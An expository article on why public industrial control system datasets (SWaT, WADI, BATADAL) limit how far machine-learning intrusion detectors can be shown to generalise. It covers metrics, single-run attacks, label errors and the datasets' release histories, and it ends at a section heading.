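# Why industrial control system datasets for machine-learning intrusion detection fail to generalise: single-run attacks, missing process data and limited scale

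## Industrial intrusion detection and what it means for a detector to generalise

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, actuators, controllers and networks that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power distribution or gas transport. Attacks on these systems can do physical damage. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021) recounts the best-known cases. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked 984 centrifuges in an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, and in December 2015 an attack disconnected 30 substations of the Kyiv power distributor for three hours.

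An intrusion detector watches an industrial control system and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack, but it doesn't block anything itself. Its main attraction is that operators can add it to an old plant. Industrial equipment stays in service for up to 30 years, and much of it lacks the computing power for encryption, whereas a detector can listen passively without changing the equipment. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed the research on such detectors and found that most of it uses machine learning, in which a program fits a model to recorded data and then uses that model to judge new data. The recordings therefore determine both what the detector learns and what anyone can find out about how well it works.

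### One tank, one valve, one level sensor

Take a water tank with a valve on its inlet and a sensor that measures the water level. Consumers draw water from the bottom. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and commands actuators such as valves and pumps, keeps the tank from running dry or overflowing. It reads the level, opens the valve if the level has dropped below, say, 500 mm, closes it above 800 mm, and starts again. This is a control loop. Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, builds a dissertation around a slightly larger version of the same tank and gives the physics in one line:

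$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{in} - q_{out}}{A}$$

Here $h$ is the water level, $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ are the flows in and out, and $A$ is the area of the tank. This simple equation rules out many changes in the water level. For example, the level cannot rise while the valve is shut. Most detectors that monitor the physical process rely on regularities of this kind, whether an engineer wrote them down or a model learned them from data.

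Real plants have many such loops. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings from all the PLCs, and operators use it to monitor and control the whole process. Researchers can record two kinds of data from a plant. Process data are time series of sensor readings and actuator states. For example, one row might give the time, a level of 640 mm and the valve state as open, and the next row gives the same variables a second later. Network data are the recorded messages between the devices, either as raw packets or as features computed from them.

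Process data and network data show different things. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, one device requests the contents of a memory address from another and gets raw bytes back. Nothing in the message identifies those bytes as a tank's water level, so packets alone may reveal very little about the tank. An intruder who scans the network for devices leaves traces in the packets but possibly none in the water level. Wolsing also points to commands that are legitimate in form but dangerous in their timing, such as closing a dam's flood gate in flood season. Research on detectors has largely split between the two kinds of data.

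Suppose an attacker falsifies the level reading so that it stays low. The PLC keeps the valve open and the tank overflows, while the loop works exactly as programmed. The process data show water flowing in but no rise in the level, and a detector could catch that contradiction. However, a jammed sensor would produce the same data. Wolsing acknowledges this overlap between faults and attacks, and adds that operators may not mind an alarm about a fault. The overlap does matter for testing, because a detector can correctly flag an anomaly without having any evidence of an attack.

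### What each kind of detector needs to learn from

A supervised detector trains on examples of both normal operation and attacks, with labels marking which seconds or packets of a recording count as attack. Wolsing calls this approach misuse detection and gives as one example a study by Perez and colleagues, who trained standard classifiers on labelled Modbus packets from a small gas pipeline. The classifiers learned which combinations of source, destination, length and commanded values went with attacks.

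An anomaly detector trains only on normal operation and raises an alarm when behaviour deviates from it. In Wolsing's other example, Feng and colleagues used a program to search attack-free recordings for rules that always held. For the tank, one such rule would be that the level is below the maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. A later violation triggers an alarm, even if nobody anticipated the attack that caused it.

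Normal data are easy to collect because the plant produces them every day. However, a recording seldom covers every state that a healthy plant can enter, and any state it omits, such as a restart after maintenance or an unusual peak in demand, is likely to trigger a false alarm. Attack data are harder to obtain because someone has to attack a plant to produce them. They may also be less useful than they would be in an office network. Malware for office computers hits the same software on millions of machines, so past examples help to detect new infections, whereas attackers of industrial plants usually tailor their work to one facility. Wolsing therefore considers supervised detection questionable for industrial plants, because it tends to find only the attacks it has learned.

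### Precision, recall and F1

To score a detector, researchers run it over a labelled recording and compare its output with the labels, point by point. A point is one second of process data or one packet. Attack points with an alarm are true positives (TP), attack points without one are false negatives (FN), and normal points with an alarm are false positives (FP). The remaining points, normal and silent, are true negatives (TN). The usual scores follow from these counts:

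$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of attack points detected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a 1,000-second recording of the tank contains 100 seconds of attack, and the detector raises an alarm for 80 seconds, 60 of them during attacks. That gives 60 true positives, 20 false positives, 40 false negatives and 880 true negatives. Precision is then 60/80, or 75%, recall is 60/100, or 60%, and F1 is 120/180, or about 67%.

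Accuracy, the share of all points that the detector gets right, would be 94% here, but a detector that never raises an alarm would reach 90% on the same recording. Public data has the same problem. *DKD-KAN* (2026), a paper on a lightweight detector, counts 395,298 normal and 54,621 attack samples in the attack file of SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a recording from a small water treatment plant in Singapore. A detector that never raises an alarm would be 88% accurate on that file.

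Recall alone is no more reliable, because a detector that always raises an alarm finds every attack. Yet in the survey by Lamberts and colleagues, only 57.4% of the 265 papers that reported recall also reported precision.

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test recording. The tank detector raised false alarms in 20 of 900 normal seconds, a rate of 2.2%. If it ran for 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, with the same 100 seconds of attack and the same error rates, it would produce about 2,220 seconds of false alarms and 60 of true ones. Precision would drop from 75% to under 3%, even though the detector had not changed. Attacks make up 12% of the SWaT attack file and surely far less of a real plant's operating time, so precision measured on that file does not carry over to a plant, even if nothing else changes.

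All these scores also count every point equally and independently of its neighbours. If the 100 attack seconds consist of one attack of 60 seconds and four of 10 seconds, a detector that finds the long one and misses the other four still gets a recall of 60%. If the water stays too high after the attacker has stopped, an alarm that continues into that period counts as an error, although an operator might well want it. Researchers have proposed time-aware metrics to address these problems, but point-based scores still made up 89.8% of metric use in the papers Lamberts and colleagues surveyed.

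### New attacks, later periods, other plants

A detector generalises if it keeps its performance on attacks, time periods or plants that were not in the data used to build it. It can generalise in one of these ways and not the others, so testing one gives little evidence about the rest.

One form of generalisation is detecting new kinds of attack. If the tank detector has trained on recordings in which someone falsifies the level reading, it may not react when someone forces the valve open. To find out whether it does, researchers have to keep every recording of valve attacks out of the training data and then score the detector on valve attacks alone. Splitting a dataset's points at random does not test this, because pieces of the same attack end up in both the training and test data. Perez and colleagues split their pipeline data this way, and Lamberts and colleagues object that the classifiers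 had probably seen samples of every attack before the test began. A high score on such a split could therefore come from a detector that recognises only old attacks.

An anomaly detector is trained without attacks, so every attack in the test is new to it unless someone used those attacks to set its alarm threshold.

Testing on new attacks also requires repetition. A detector that catches half of all valve attacks will pass a test with one valve attack half of the time. A single-run attack, meaning one that is never repeated under the same or varied conditions, shows only whether the detector caught it that time, so it can't give a detection rate. SWaT, one of the two most used public datasets, consists of such attacks, and Lamberts and colleagues call it "nearly useless" for judging how well a detector finds one particular class of attack. The other is the gas pipeline data that Perez and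 colleagues used, which Morris and colleagues recorded on a laboratory pipeline. It repeats its attacks, sometimes with variations, but lacks the separate attack-free part that an anomaly detector needs for training.

A detector also needs to generalise over time, because a plant's normal behaviour changes as pumps wear, operators change settings and demand varies with the season. A detector trained in spring may raise false alarms in summer. Testing for this requires recordings of the same plant made weeks or months apart. The later recording should include a long stretch known to be free of attacks, for counting false alarms, and some attacks if the test also measures recall. The usual SWaT recording covers eleven days in December 2015, which is too short. Versions from 2017, 2019 and 2020 exist, but according to *DKD-KAN* most studies use the one from 2015.

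Generalising to another plant is the most ambitious of these aims, and it can mean two things. The first is that a model trained at plant A runs unchanged at plant B. This rarely makes sense for process data, because SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators, its sister dataset WADI (Water Distribution) has 127 measurement points, and there is no general way to match their columns. The second, more modest meaning is that the same method works at plant B after retraining there, with no redesign by hand. Wolsing mostly has this second meaning in mind, and has a good reason to want it, since plants are rarely identical and a method that works in only one plant can protect only that plant. Testing it requires datasets from at least two plants, preferably recorded by different teams, each with enough normal operation for retraining and enough labelled attacks for scoring.

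### Why so much rests on a few public datasets

Researchers mostly cannot collect this data from working plants. Attacking a live plant to record data could damage equipment or disrupt the process. Companies are also reluctant to share ordinary operating data because, as Conti and colleagues explain, it might reveal trade secrets or show attackers where the plant is weak. Researchers therefore build testbeds, which are physical, simulated or mixed installations made for experiments. Testbeds cost money and are hard to share, but datasets recorded on them are easy to share and let different teams compare their detectors on the same attacks.

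The best evidence of how heavily the field relies on particular datasets covers papers published up to the end of 2021. Lamberts and colleagues searched four literature databases in December 2022 and kept 609 papers from that period that proposed an industrial intrusion detector. Of these, 509 tested on a single dataset, and the average was 1.3 datasets per paper. Only 33.3% of the papers used any public dataset, and the rest relied on private data that outsiders cannot check. The two most used public datasets were the Morris gas pipeline data, which appeared in 11.8% of all papers, and SWaT, which appeared in 9.0%. At least one of the two appeared in 20.4% of all papers, or about three in five of those that used public data. The other datasets that come up most in discussions of water and power plants were rarely used. BATADAL, a simulated water network, appeared in 1.6% of papers, HAI,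 a mixed power and water testbed, in 1.1%, and WADI in 1.0%.

Papers that used several datasets did not always test on different plants either. The most frequent pairings were of datasets from the same makers, and among the common combinations, only seven papers paired data from two sources. For most published detectors, then, the experiments did not test performance on other plants.

These figures exclude detectors tested only on recordings from office networks, because the survey admitted only papers that used some industrial data. In an earlier review of deep-learning detectors, Balla and colleagues found that such recordings made up more than half of the dataset uses they counted. Practice was also shifting towards public datasets, which made up 54.7% of all datasets used in 2021. That is well above the long-run level, though the 54.7% is a share of datasets and the 33.3% is a share of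 papers.

Wolsing's dissertation of January 2026 still rests on the same 609 papers, and newer counts measure other things. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) gathers the 83 datasets covered by 18 reviews and comparative studies published between 2019 and 2026. SWaT appears in 12 of the 18, WADI in nine, and BATADAL, HAI and EPIC (a small power-grid testbed) in five each. This measures how often reviewers discuss a dataset, which is only a rough guide to how often researchers test on it. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) likewise describes SWaT as one of the most widely used datasets, but gives no count. None of these sources suggests that the concentration of 2021 has disappeared, but its present size is unknown.

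The newer reviews give more detail about where the data come from. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh complain that too few datasets contain real operational traffic, and Kampourakis and colleagues count 13 of the 83 datasets (15.7%) as operational. That share overstates how much operational data comes from industrial systems, because most of the 13 are recordings of internet-connected consumer devices or of buildings. Kampourakis and colleagues list 29 datasets as industrial in the strict sense. Only two of these, an energy-management log and a set of heating and ventilation traces, come from real operation, and neither contains any attacks.

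## SWaT: a small water treatment plant in which each attack was recorded once

SWaT is a working, scaled-down water treatment plant that produces 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of filtered water a minute. iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built it for experiments. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the plant and the recording that most studies use.

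Water passes through six stages. The first takes in raw water and stores it in a tank. The second checks the water's quality and adds chemicals if needed, and the third pushes it through ultrafiltration membranes. Ultraviolet lamps in the fourth stage destroy any remaining chlorine, reverse osmosis in the fifth removes inorganic impurities, and the sixth stores the clean water. The plant can send treated water back to the first tank, but during the recording the team drained it to imitate delivery to a city. Each stage has its own PLC, and a SCADA workstation oversees all six.

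The process data have 51 columns, which Kim, Yun and Kim divide into 25 sensors and 26 actuators. According to Goh and colleagues' table, eight of the actuators are backup pumps, one pump did not exist yet and another was out of use during the recording. If a backup pump never runs in normal operation, a detector can learn only that the pump is off.

### Eleven days from an empty plant

The team emptied the tanks before it began recording. According to *Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020), the process data run from 4 pm on 22 December 2015 to just before 3 pm on 2 January 2016. A historian, the server that stores a plant's readings, logged all 51 values once a second, producing 946,722 rows. The team also recorded network traffic, but many studies ignore it, including those of Lin and colleagues and Wolsing.

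The usual description of SWaT, from Goh and colleagues, is seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks. The row counts don't quite fit this. At one row a second, the attack file's 449,919 rows cover 5.2 days, and the remaining 496,803 rows cover 5.75 days of normal operation, less than the description suggests. The normal part touches seven calendar dates, which may explain the "seven days". The attack period also contains plenty of normal operation between attacks.

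The normal part of the recording also includes the plant's start-up. The first tank took about five hours to reach its working level, and the tanks in the third and fourth stages took about six. A detector trained on those hours learns to treat the start-up of an empty plant as normal behaviour. In 2018 iTrust issued a second version of the normal file without its first 30 minutes, when the plant was draining a tank and the level changed although the flow meters showed no flow. Researchers have trimmed the file by different amounts. Kim, Yun and Kim trained on 480,800 rows, and Garg, Zhang and colleagues on 473,400. Two papers that report results on SWaT may therefore have included different amounts of the start-up in their training data.

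The attacks came after the normal period. They falsified sensor readings, changed the state of pumps and valves, or did both. Anyone who acted on the plant had to log the start and end time, the target, the value and the intended effect, and the team labelled the rows by hand from this log. An attack label in SWaT therefore marks when someone was attacking, which can differ by hours from when the plant was behaving abnormally.

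### Thirty-six attacks or forty-one

Sources give different numbers of attacks for SWaT. Goh and colleagues give 36, while iTrust's release page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives 41 for the same four or five days. Kim, Yun and Kim (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, worked from iTrust's published attack list, which has 41 numbered entries. Five of them (numbers 5, 9, 12, 15 and 18) had no physical impact, which leaves 36.

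Not all of the other 36 attacks affected the plant. Attack 4 targeted a valve that has no column in the dataset, and the attack list records no impact. Attack 14 failed because its target tank was already full. In attack 29, mechanical interlocks kept three dosing pumps from starting. Kim and colleagues found no change in the data at that time, and they consider all three attacks impossible to detect. Duque Anton and Schotten (2020), in *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data*, count 18 of the 41 attacks as having no observable influence on the process.

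The number of attacks used as the denominator can change the detection rate more than a new detection method does. Kim and colleagues' detector, a neural network that predicts the next reading and raises an alarm when the prediction is far off, found 29 attacks. That is 71% of 41, 81% of 36, or 88% of the 33 they thought detectable. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, count 35 attack events, because two attacks ran back to back and merged into one.

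Goh and colleagues classify 26 of the 36 attacks as targeting a single point in a single stage, such as one valve or one level sensor. The other ten involved several points, several stages or both.

According to the attack list, the attacks also ranged in length from about two minutes to 9.5 hours. The longest was attack 28, which switched off the pump that feeds the reverse-osmosis tank. Goh and colleagues, however, write that the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour. Garg and colleagues measure attack 28 at 598 minutes, presumably because they included attack 27, which had the same pump among its targets and ended one second before attack 28 began.

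In seconds, attack 28 comes to 34,200. The whole file has 54,621 attack seconds, so this one attack accounts for about 63% of them:

$$\frac{9.5 \times 3600}{54{,}621} \approx 0.63$$

The other 35 attacks make up the remaining 20,400 seconds or so, an average of just under ten minutes each. A detector that found only attack 28 would have a recall of 63%, so Garg and colleagues shortened that attack before scoring.

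### A tank that stays too full

The effects of the first attack in the file do not coincide with the attack itself. Wolsing plots four hours of data from the plant's first stage, which has a tank with a motorised inlet valve, a level sensor, an outlet pump with a backup, and a flow meter on each side. In normal operation, the water level rises to about 800 mm while the valve is open and falls once the valve has closed and the pump is running.

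Then the attack forces the valve open. *DAICS* (2020), a paper on another neural-network detector, gives the duration as 15 minutes and the aim as an overflow. The inflow with the valve open is about 2.5 cubic metres an hour, so up to 625 extra litres enter the tank, and the level rises past its usual maximum. Every row is labelled normal from the second after the attack ends, but Wolsing's plot shows the level staying too high for a while before it returns to about 800 mm.

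This follows from the tank equation. Integrating it over time gives the level at any moment $t$:

$$h(t) = h(0) + \frac{1}{A}\int_0^t \left(q_{in} - q_{out}\right)\,d\tau$$

The tank level depends on all the water that has flowed in and out since the start. Closing the valve stops the surplus from growing, but the pump still has to drain the extra water through the outlet, so the level can't return to normal in seconds as the valve position can.

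Goh and colleagues show a more drastic case. On the evening of 29 December, an attack held the reading of the same level sensor at 700 mm for 12 minutes with the outlet pump off, again aiming to cause an overflow. The data settled down nearly two hours later. A detector that raised an alarm from the start of this attack until the tank had recovered would have a precision of about 10% against the labels, because it would be right for 12 minutes and wrong for more than an hour and a half. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) gives another example, attack 30, which aimed to run the first tank dry. The plant again took a long time to return to its normal cycle.

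Kim and colleagues allowed for the plant's recovery time by counting any alarm up to 15 minutes after an attack as a detection. Two of the false alarms they counted in the first stage were still after-effects of attacks, which had lasted longer than 15 minutes. No fixed allowance will suit every attack, because the recovery time depends on what the attack did. Goh and colleagues note that disturbed flow rates settle quickly, while other attacks have a stronger effect and need more time. They add that some attacks do not take effect immediately, so a label can start before the attack has any effect, as well as end before the plant has recovered.

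The mismatch is worse for supervised detectors, because a detector trained on part of the attack file learns from rows labelled "normal" even though the tank is overfilled.

### What a single run leaves open

A short calculation shows what the lack of repetition costs.

Imagine that a detector catches a given kind of attack with some probability $p$. The outcome can vary because the tank levels differ each time, the sensors are noisy and the attack may begin at a different point in the plant's cycle. If a team runs the attack $n$ times, the share of runs in which the detector catches it will scatter around $p$ with a standard error of

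$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a detector that catches half of such attacks, 25 runs give a detection rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is rough but usable. With one run, the standard error is 50 points, and the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, both far from the true 50%. Retraining the detector several times does not help, because it measures the randomness of training while the plant and the attack stay the same.

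A single run also makes it hard to tell a detection from a coincidence. Kim and colleagues credit an earlier detector from the security company Kaspersky with finding attack 29, in which the pumps never started and nothing changed in the data. The detector attributed its alarm to two sensors that the attack had not touched, so it was most likely a false alarm that happened to coincide with the attack. If attack 29 had been run ten times, the coincidence would have been clear.

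#### Pooling the attacks

Several attacks share a target, so one could perhaps treat them as rough repetitions. Five attacks in Kim and colleagues' table involve the level sensor of the ultrafiltration tank. Their detector found all five and Kaspersky's found three. This is weak evidence that theirs is better, because the detectors disagree on only two attacks, and if they were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same detector half of the time.

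Pooling all 36 attacks gives a larger sample, in which each missed attack lowers the detection rate by 2.8 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' detector found 29 attacks (81%) and Kaspersky's found 25 (69%), a difference of 11 points. The two disagreed on twelve attacks, eight of which only Kim and colleagues' detector found. If the detectors were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time. So even an 11-point lead is weak evidence that one detector is better, and a lead of one or two attacks is hardly evidence at all.

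The pooled rate is also uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for 29 out of 36 is about 65% to 90%, and it assumes the attacks are a random sample of a larger population. Goh and colleagues instead selected them with an attack model, and they remark that the number of possible scenarios is infinite. A team with different ideas about what to attack might have produced a much easier or much harder set.

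#### The attack or the state of the plant

The effect of an attack depends on the state of the plant when it starts. Attacks 14 and 17 both targeted the valve that drains the ultrafiltration unit after cleaning. Attack 14 failed because the tank was full, and the detector of Kim and colleagues missed it but caught attack 17. The detector may well find attacks on this valve whenever they have an effect, but two attacks are too few to establish that. Attack 24 switched off two dosing pumps but had only a small impact because a pump further upstream was already off. The recording does not show how easy this attack would have been to detect at another time of day.

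Separating the attack from the state of the plant would require running the same attack from several starting states, and several attacks from the same starting state. The recording schedule makes this separation harder, because some later attacks began while the plant was still affected by earlier ones. The team sometimes let the plant settle before the next attack, but a few ten-minute attacks had gaps of only ten minutes between them. Duque Anton and Schotten find four attacks in the first two hours of the attack file. The second switched on the backup outlet pump, which also drains the tank that the first had overfilled, so it may have shortened the recovery from the first.

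In three cases the attacks are so close together that Kim and colleagues could not tell them apart. The gaps are 0, 42 and 1 seconds, and their detector uses 100-second windows. Attacks 19 and 20, for example, both falsified a conductivity reading that normally stays below 15. Attack 19 set it to 16 and attack 20 to 255. The detector responded strongly to the second value, so Kim and colleagues count attack 19 as missed. A less careful evaluation could have credited the detector with detecting both attacks.

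#### Training on one run and testing on another

A supervised detector should recognise an attack it was trained on, even if the details differ the second time. This could be tested by training on one run of an attack and scoring on another, but SWaT contains only one run of each. Splitting that run between training and testing brings back the problem of the random split in the pipeline study by Perez and colleagues, because a detector can do well by memorising the part it was trained on.

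A milder form of cutting the run in two remains common. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) correctly trains its detectors only on normal rows, but then uses labelled rows to choose the alarm threshold. For the detectors that judge each second separately, it divides the rows so that the validation and test parts have the same share of attacks. Attack 28 accounts for 63% of all attack seconds, so the threshold and the final score almost certainly both depend on it.

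Researchers can instead hold out whole attacks with SWaT, but this tests whether a detector can find new attacks, which is a different question. They would also have to treat back-to-back attacks as one block, and the result would be only a pooled average, with the uncertainty described above.

Repeating every attack many times would have taken a lot of plant time. If each attack needed two hours of recovery, 25 runs of 36 attacks would occupy the plant for 75 days. Running fewer attacks more times each would have been feasible, but iTrust chose variety. That choice was reasonable for the first dataset of its kind, though it has made SWaT awkward to use as a benchmark.

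### Why researchers use it anyway

SWaT filled a gap in the public datasets for intrusion detection. When Goh and colleagues published it, most of these datasets contained only network traffic, much of it from imitations of military office networks. The industrial alternatives they knew of came from a simulation or very small laboratory set-ups. SWaT has real pumps, membranes and water, so its data contain the noise, delays and odd behaviour of physical equipment. One valve, for example, has a third recorded state besides open and closed because it takes time to move.

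The normal recording is also long enough to learn from. Lin and colleagues trained a model that turns the level of the first tank into a sequence of events: slowly up, quickly up, constant, quickly down. The model contains a loop that describes the tank filling and emptying, and each step occurs between 67 and 82 times in the training data. Anomaly detectors benefit most from this kind of repetition, which SWaT's attacks lack.

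Even the recording of normal operation is limited. The main outlet pump's backup stayed off throughout it, and Kim and colleagues report that their model could not learn how the two pumps relate. When attack 35 kept the backup off and the main pump on, the first-stage model barely reacted. The detector caught the attack only through its effect on the third stage.

The documentation may be the dataset's greatest strength. The attack list gives times, targets, intended effects and sometimes the reason for a failure, so Kim and colleagues could examine each of the seven attacks they missed and explain most of them. Much of the criticism above would be impossible without the detail iTrust published. Everyone has access to the same files, so Lin and colleagues could compare their detector directly with two earlier ones.

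By the end of August 2019, iTrust had counted 412 downloads of SWaT, more than twice as many as for any of its other datasets. In a newsletter from the COVID-19 period, iTrust reported 2,810 downloads across all its datasets, with requests from 66 countries.

### The later releases

iTrust has kept recording. Its overview page, *Datasets*, lists twelve numbered SWaT releases, from A1 to A12, and its release notes describe most of them:

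| Release | Normal operation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2, December 2015 | about 5.75 days before the attacks | 41 on the list, 36 by the usual count |
| A3, June 2017 | 136 hours | none |
| A4 and A5, July 2019 | 3 hours | 6 within one hour |
| A6, December 2019 | 3 hours | 6 within one hour, using malware |
| A7, June 2020 | four runs of 2 or 4 hours | none |
| A8, June 2021 | only name and date listed | only name and date listed |
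| A9, November 2022 | only name and date listed | only name and date listed |
| A10, December 2023 | 105 hours | none |
| A11, February 2026 | only name and date listed | only name and date listed |
| A12, March 2026 | only name and date listed | only name and date listed |

Several of these revise earlier datasets. A2 contains the revised normal files from 2015, and A5 corrects the format of some fields in A4. The December 2023 recording still appears as A9 in the release notes, so "A9" alone in a paper could refer to either of two datasets.

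The long attack-free recordings from 2017 and 2023 are the most useful additions, because researchers can use them to count the false alarms of a detector trained on the 2015 data. The 2023 recording is harder to interpret because iTrust ran SWaT together with its water distribution testbed, WADI, for 100 of the 105 hours. Any difference from the 2015 data could therefore come from running the two together as well as from the eight years between the recordings.

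The July 2019 release has six attacks in a single hour. Goh and colleagues saw a 12-minute attack disturb the level in the first tank for nearly two hours, so it seems unlikely that all six began with the plant in a normal state. The December 2019 release broadens the range of effects by adding attacks in which malware on an engineering workstation stole stored plant data or disrupted the process. The release notes do not describe any of these attacks as a repetition of one from 2015 or as a series of runs under varied conditions.

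iTrust also publishes data from its security exercises, in which outside teams attack the plant while others try to detect them. Its page on the *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* describes three days of data from 2017 and four days from August 2019. Here the participants chose the attacks. This makes the data a welcome check on the habits of a single team, but nobody set out to run the same attack twice, and any repetition would be an accident.

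It is unclear whether the February and March 2026 releases change this, because iTrust's overview doesn't describe their contents. Recent studies still use the 2015 attack file. *SRLR* (2025), which proposes a way to recover a PLC's control logic from data, tests on the file's 449,919 rows, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026) reports the same 12.14% share of attack points.

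## WADI and BATADAL: water distribution on a testbed and in simulation

SWaT ends where the clean water leaves the plant. The water then travels through pipes, tanks and pumping stations across a town, and a utility can't keep all of that equipment behind a fence. Two public datasets cover this part of the water supply. WADI comes from a second physical testbed at iTrust, and BATADAL comes from a computer simulation of a town's network that researchers made for a 2017 competition, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms. The two have no equipment in common, but *On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (Tantawy, 2022) attributes BATADAL to the WADI testbed, possibly because iTrust distributes both datasets.

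### A distribution network in a laboratory

WADI opened in July 2016 and moves about 38 litres of water a minute, twice as much as SWaT. *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, a page from SUTD, the university that houses iTrust, describes the testbed's three stages. In the first, two tanks store raw water from the public supply or from SWaT. In the second, the water goes to two elevated reservoirs and then, by gravity or with booster pumps, to six consumer tanks that represent customers. When a consumer tank is full, it drains into the third stage's return tank, and the water goes back to the first stage.

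iTrust had more in mind than intrusion detection. The testbed can imitate leaks and the injection of harmful chemicals, and since it can take in SWaT's water, researchers can study how an attack on a treatment plant spreads to the distribution network behind it.

The main dataset covers 16 days of operation, 14 normal and two with attacks, with a reading every second. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) reports that the attacks aimed to stop the water supply to the consumer tanks. The attackers opened valves and falsified sensor readings, and they partly concealed their actions.

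*DKD-KAN* counts 9,948 attack seconds among the 172,801 in the attack file. That is 5.8%, about half the share in SWaT. The 15 attacks lasted 11 minutes on average, with about three hours of normal operation for each.

### Conflicting counts and three releases

Papers give different counts of WADI's variables, mostly because they count at different stages of cleaning the same file. As *DKD-KAN* explains, the original file has 130 columns. Three hold the row number, date and time, which leaves 127, the figure Wolsing uses. Four of the 127 are completely empty, which leaves the 123 sensors and actuators iTrust advertises. Kravchik and Shabtai count 126 and don't explain the difference.

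Sources disagree on the number of attacks. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page on the recordings gives 15, Wolsing gives 14, and Kravchik and Shabtai give 16, as did an earlier study they cite. None gives a reason for its figure. The 14 could come from counting unbroken blocks of attack labels, which would combine two attacks that touch or overlap. Garg and colleagues counted one SWaT attack too few for this reason. The 16 appears in work on the 2017 files, before iTrust corrected its table of attacks, but iTrust's own description of those files gives 15. Detecting 12 attacks would therefore give a detection rate of 75%, 80% or 86%, depending on the total used.

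The first release of WADI, from October 2017, had no attack labels, and *DKD-KAN* describes it as the most studied version. Researchers had to make their own labels from a timetable in a separate document, and some of the timetable's entries were wrong. Suppose it puts one of 15 equally long attacks on the wrong day. A perfect detector's alarms during that attack would count as false, and its silence during the wrongly labelled period would count as a miss. Its precision, recall and F1 would all be 93%. New methods often differ from old ones by about this much.

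iTrust corrected the dates and added labels in a second release in late 2019. It also deleted readings from periods when the plant had been unstable. The scale of this deletion is easy to miss, because people still describe the normal file as 14 days long. Kravchik and Shabtai had 1,209,610 normal rows from the first release, which is 14 days almost to the second. Wolsing has 784,571 from the second:

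$$\frac{784{,}571}{86{,}400} \approx 9.1 \text{ days}$$

iTrust removed about 35% of the normal-operation data. If all of it was removed because of instability, the plant was unstable for about a third of the time when nobody was attacking it. A detector trained on the remaining rows learns only WADI's stable operation. If it reads consecutive rows as a continuous sequence, it will also see a sudden jump wherever iTrust cut out a stretch. The deleted rows are still in the 2017 files and would be useful for counting false alarms, since real plants also have unstable periods.

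The third release is WADI's side of the attack-free joint run with SWaT in December 2023, and it adds 335 GB of WADI network traffic. Researchers could use it to check whether a detector trained on the 2017 data raises false alarms six years later. However, one consumer tank had a faulty sensor, and iTrust set the flow there to zero for the whole run to avoid triggering it. The detector might raise an alarm about the zero flow, which would not be evidence of how the plant had aged.

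iTrust lists no later release of WADI, so every attack in the dataset still comes from the same two days in 2017.

### BATADAL's simulated town

BATADAL simulates the water network of a town called C-Town. The network is based on a real medium-sized one and has 429 pipes, 388 junctions, seven storage tanks, eleven pumps, five valves and one reservoir. Nine PLCs control it, and they depend on each other. For example, one reads the level of a tank and sends it to another, which switches the pumps that fill that tank. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulation, which uses EPANET, the standard program for modelling water distribution, and an add-on that inserts attacks.

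The 43 variables are the levels of the seven tanks, twelve pressures, and the flow and status of each pump and of one valve. The BATADAL data for a whole town have about a third as many columns as the data from the WADI laboratory. The simulation ran in 15-minute steps, but the organisers released only hourly readings.

They released the data in three files between November 2016 and February 2017:

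| File | Length | Attacks | Hours under attack | What entrants knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset 1 | 365 days | none | 0 | that it contained no attacks |
| Training dataset 2 | 174 days | 7 | 492 | labels for 219 of the attack hours |
| Test dataset | 87 days | 7 | 407 | nothing about the attacks |

The attacks were long, lasting from 24 to 110 hours. They made tanks overflow or run low, and switched a pump on or slowed one down. Most also falsified the data the SCADA system recorded, to hide the effect.

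#### Labels with deliberate gaps

The organisers wanted the second training file to resemble the aftermath of a real incident, when investigators know about some of the intrusions and only roughly when they happened. They labelled all 60 hours of one attack, left two attacks unlabelled, and labelled parts of the other four. For one of those four, which also lasted 60 hours, they labelled only seven hours.

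These gaps were part of the exercise, and Taormina and colleagues published the complete labels afterwards. *DKD-KAN* treats the gaps as annotation errors and gives them as a reason for not using BATADAL. WaterFutures' download page, *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)*, still lists the partly labelled file. Treating every unlabelled row in that file as normal mislabels 273 hours of attack. A perfect detector would then have a precision of 219/492, or 45%, and a supervised detector would learn to treat more than half of the attack hours as normal operation.

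### How the competition scored speed and accuracy

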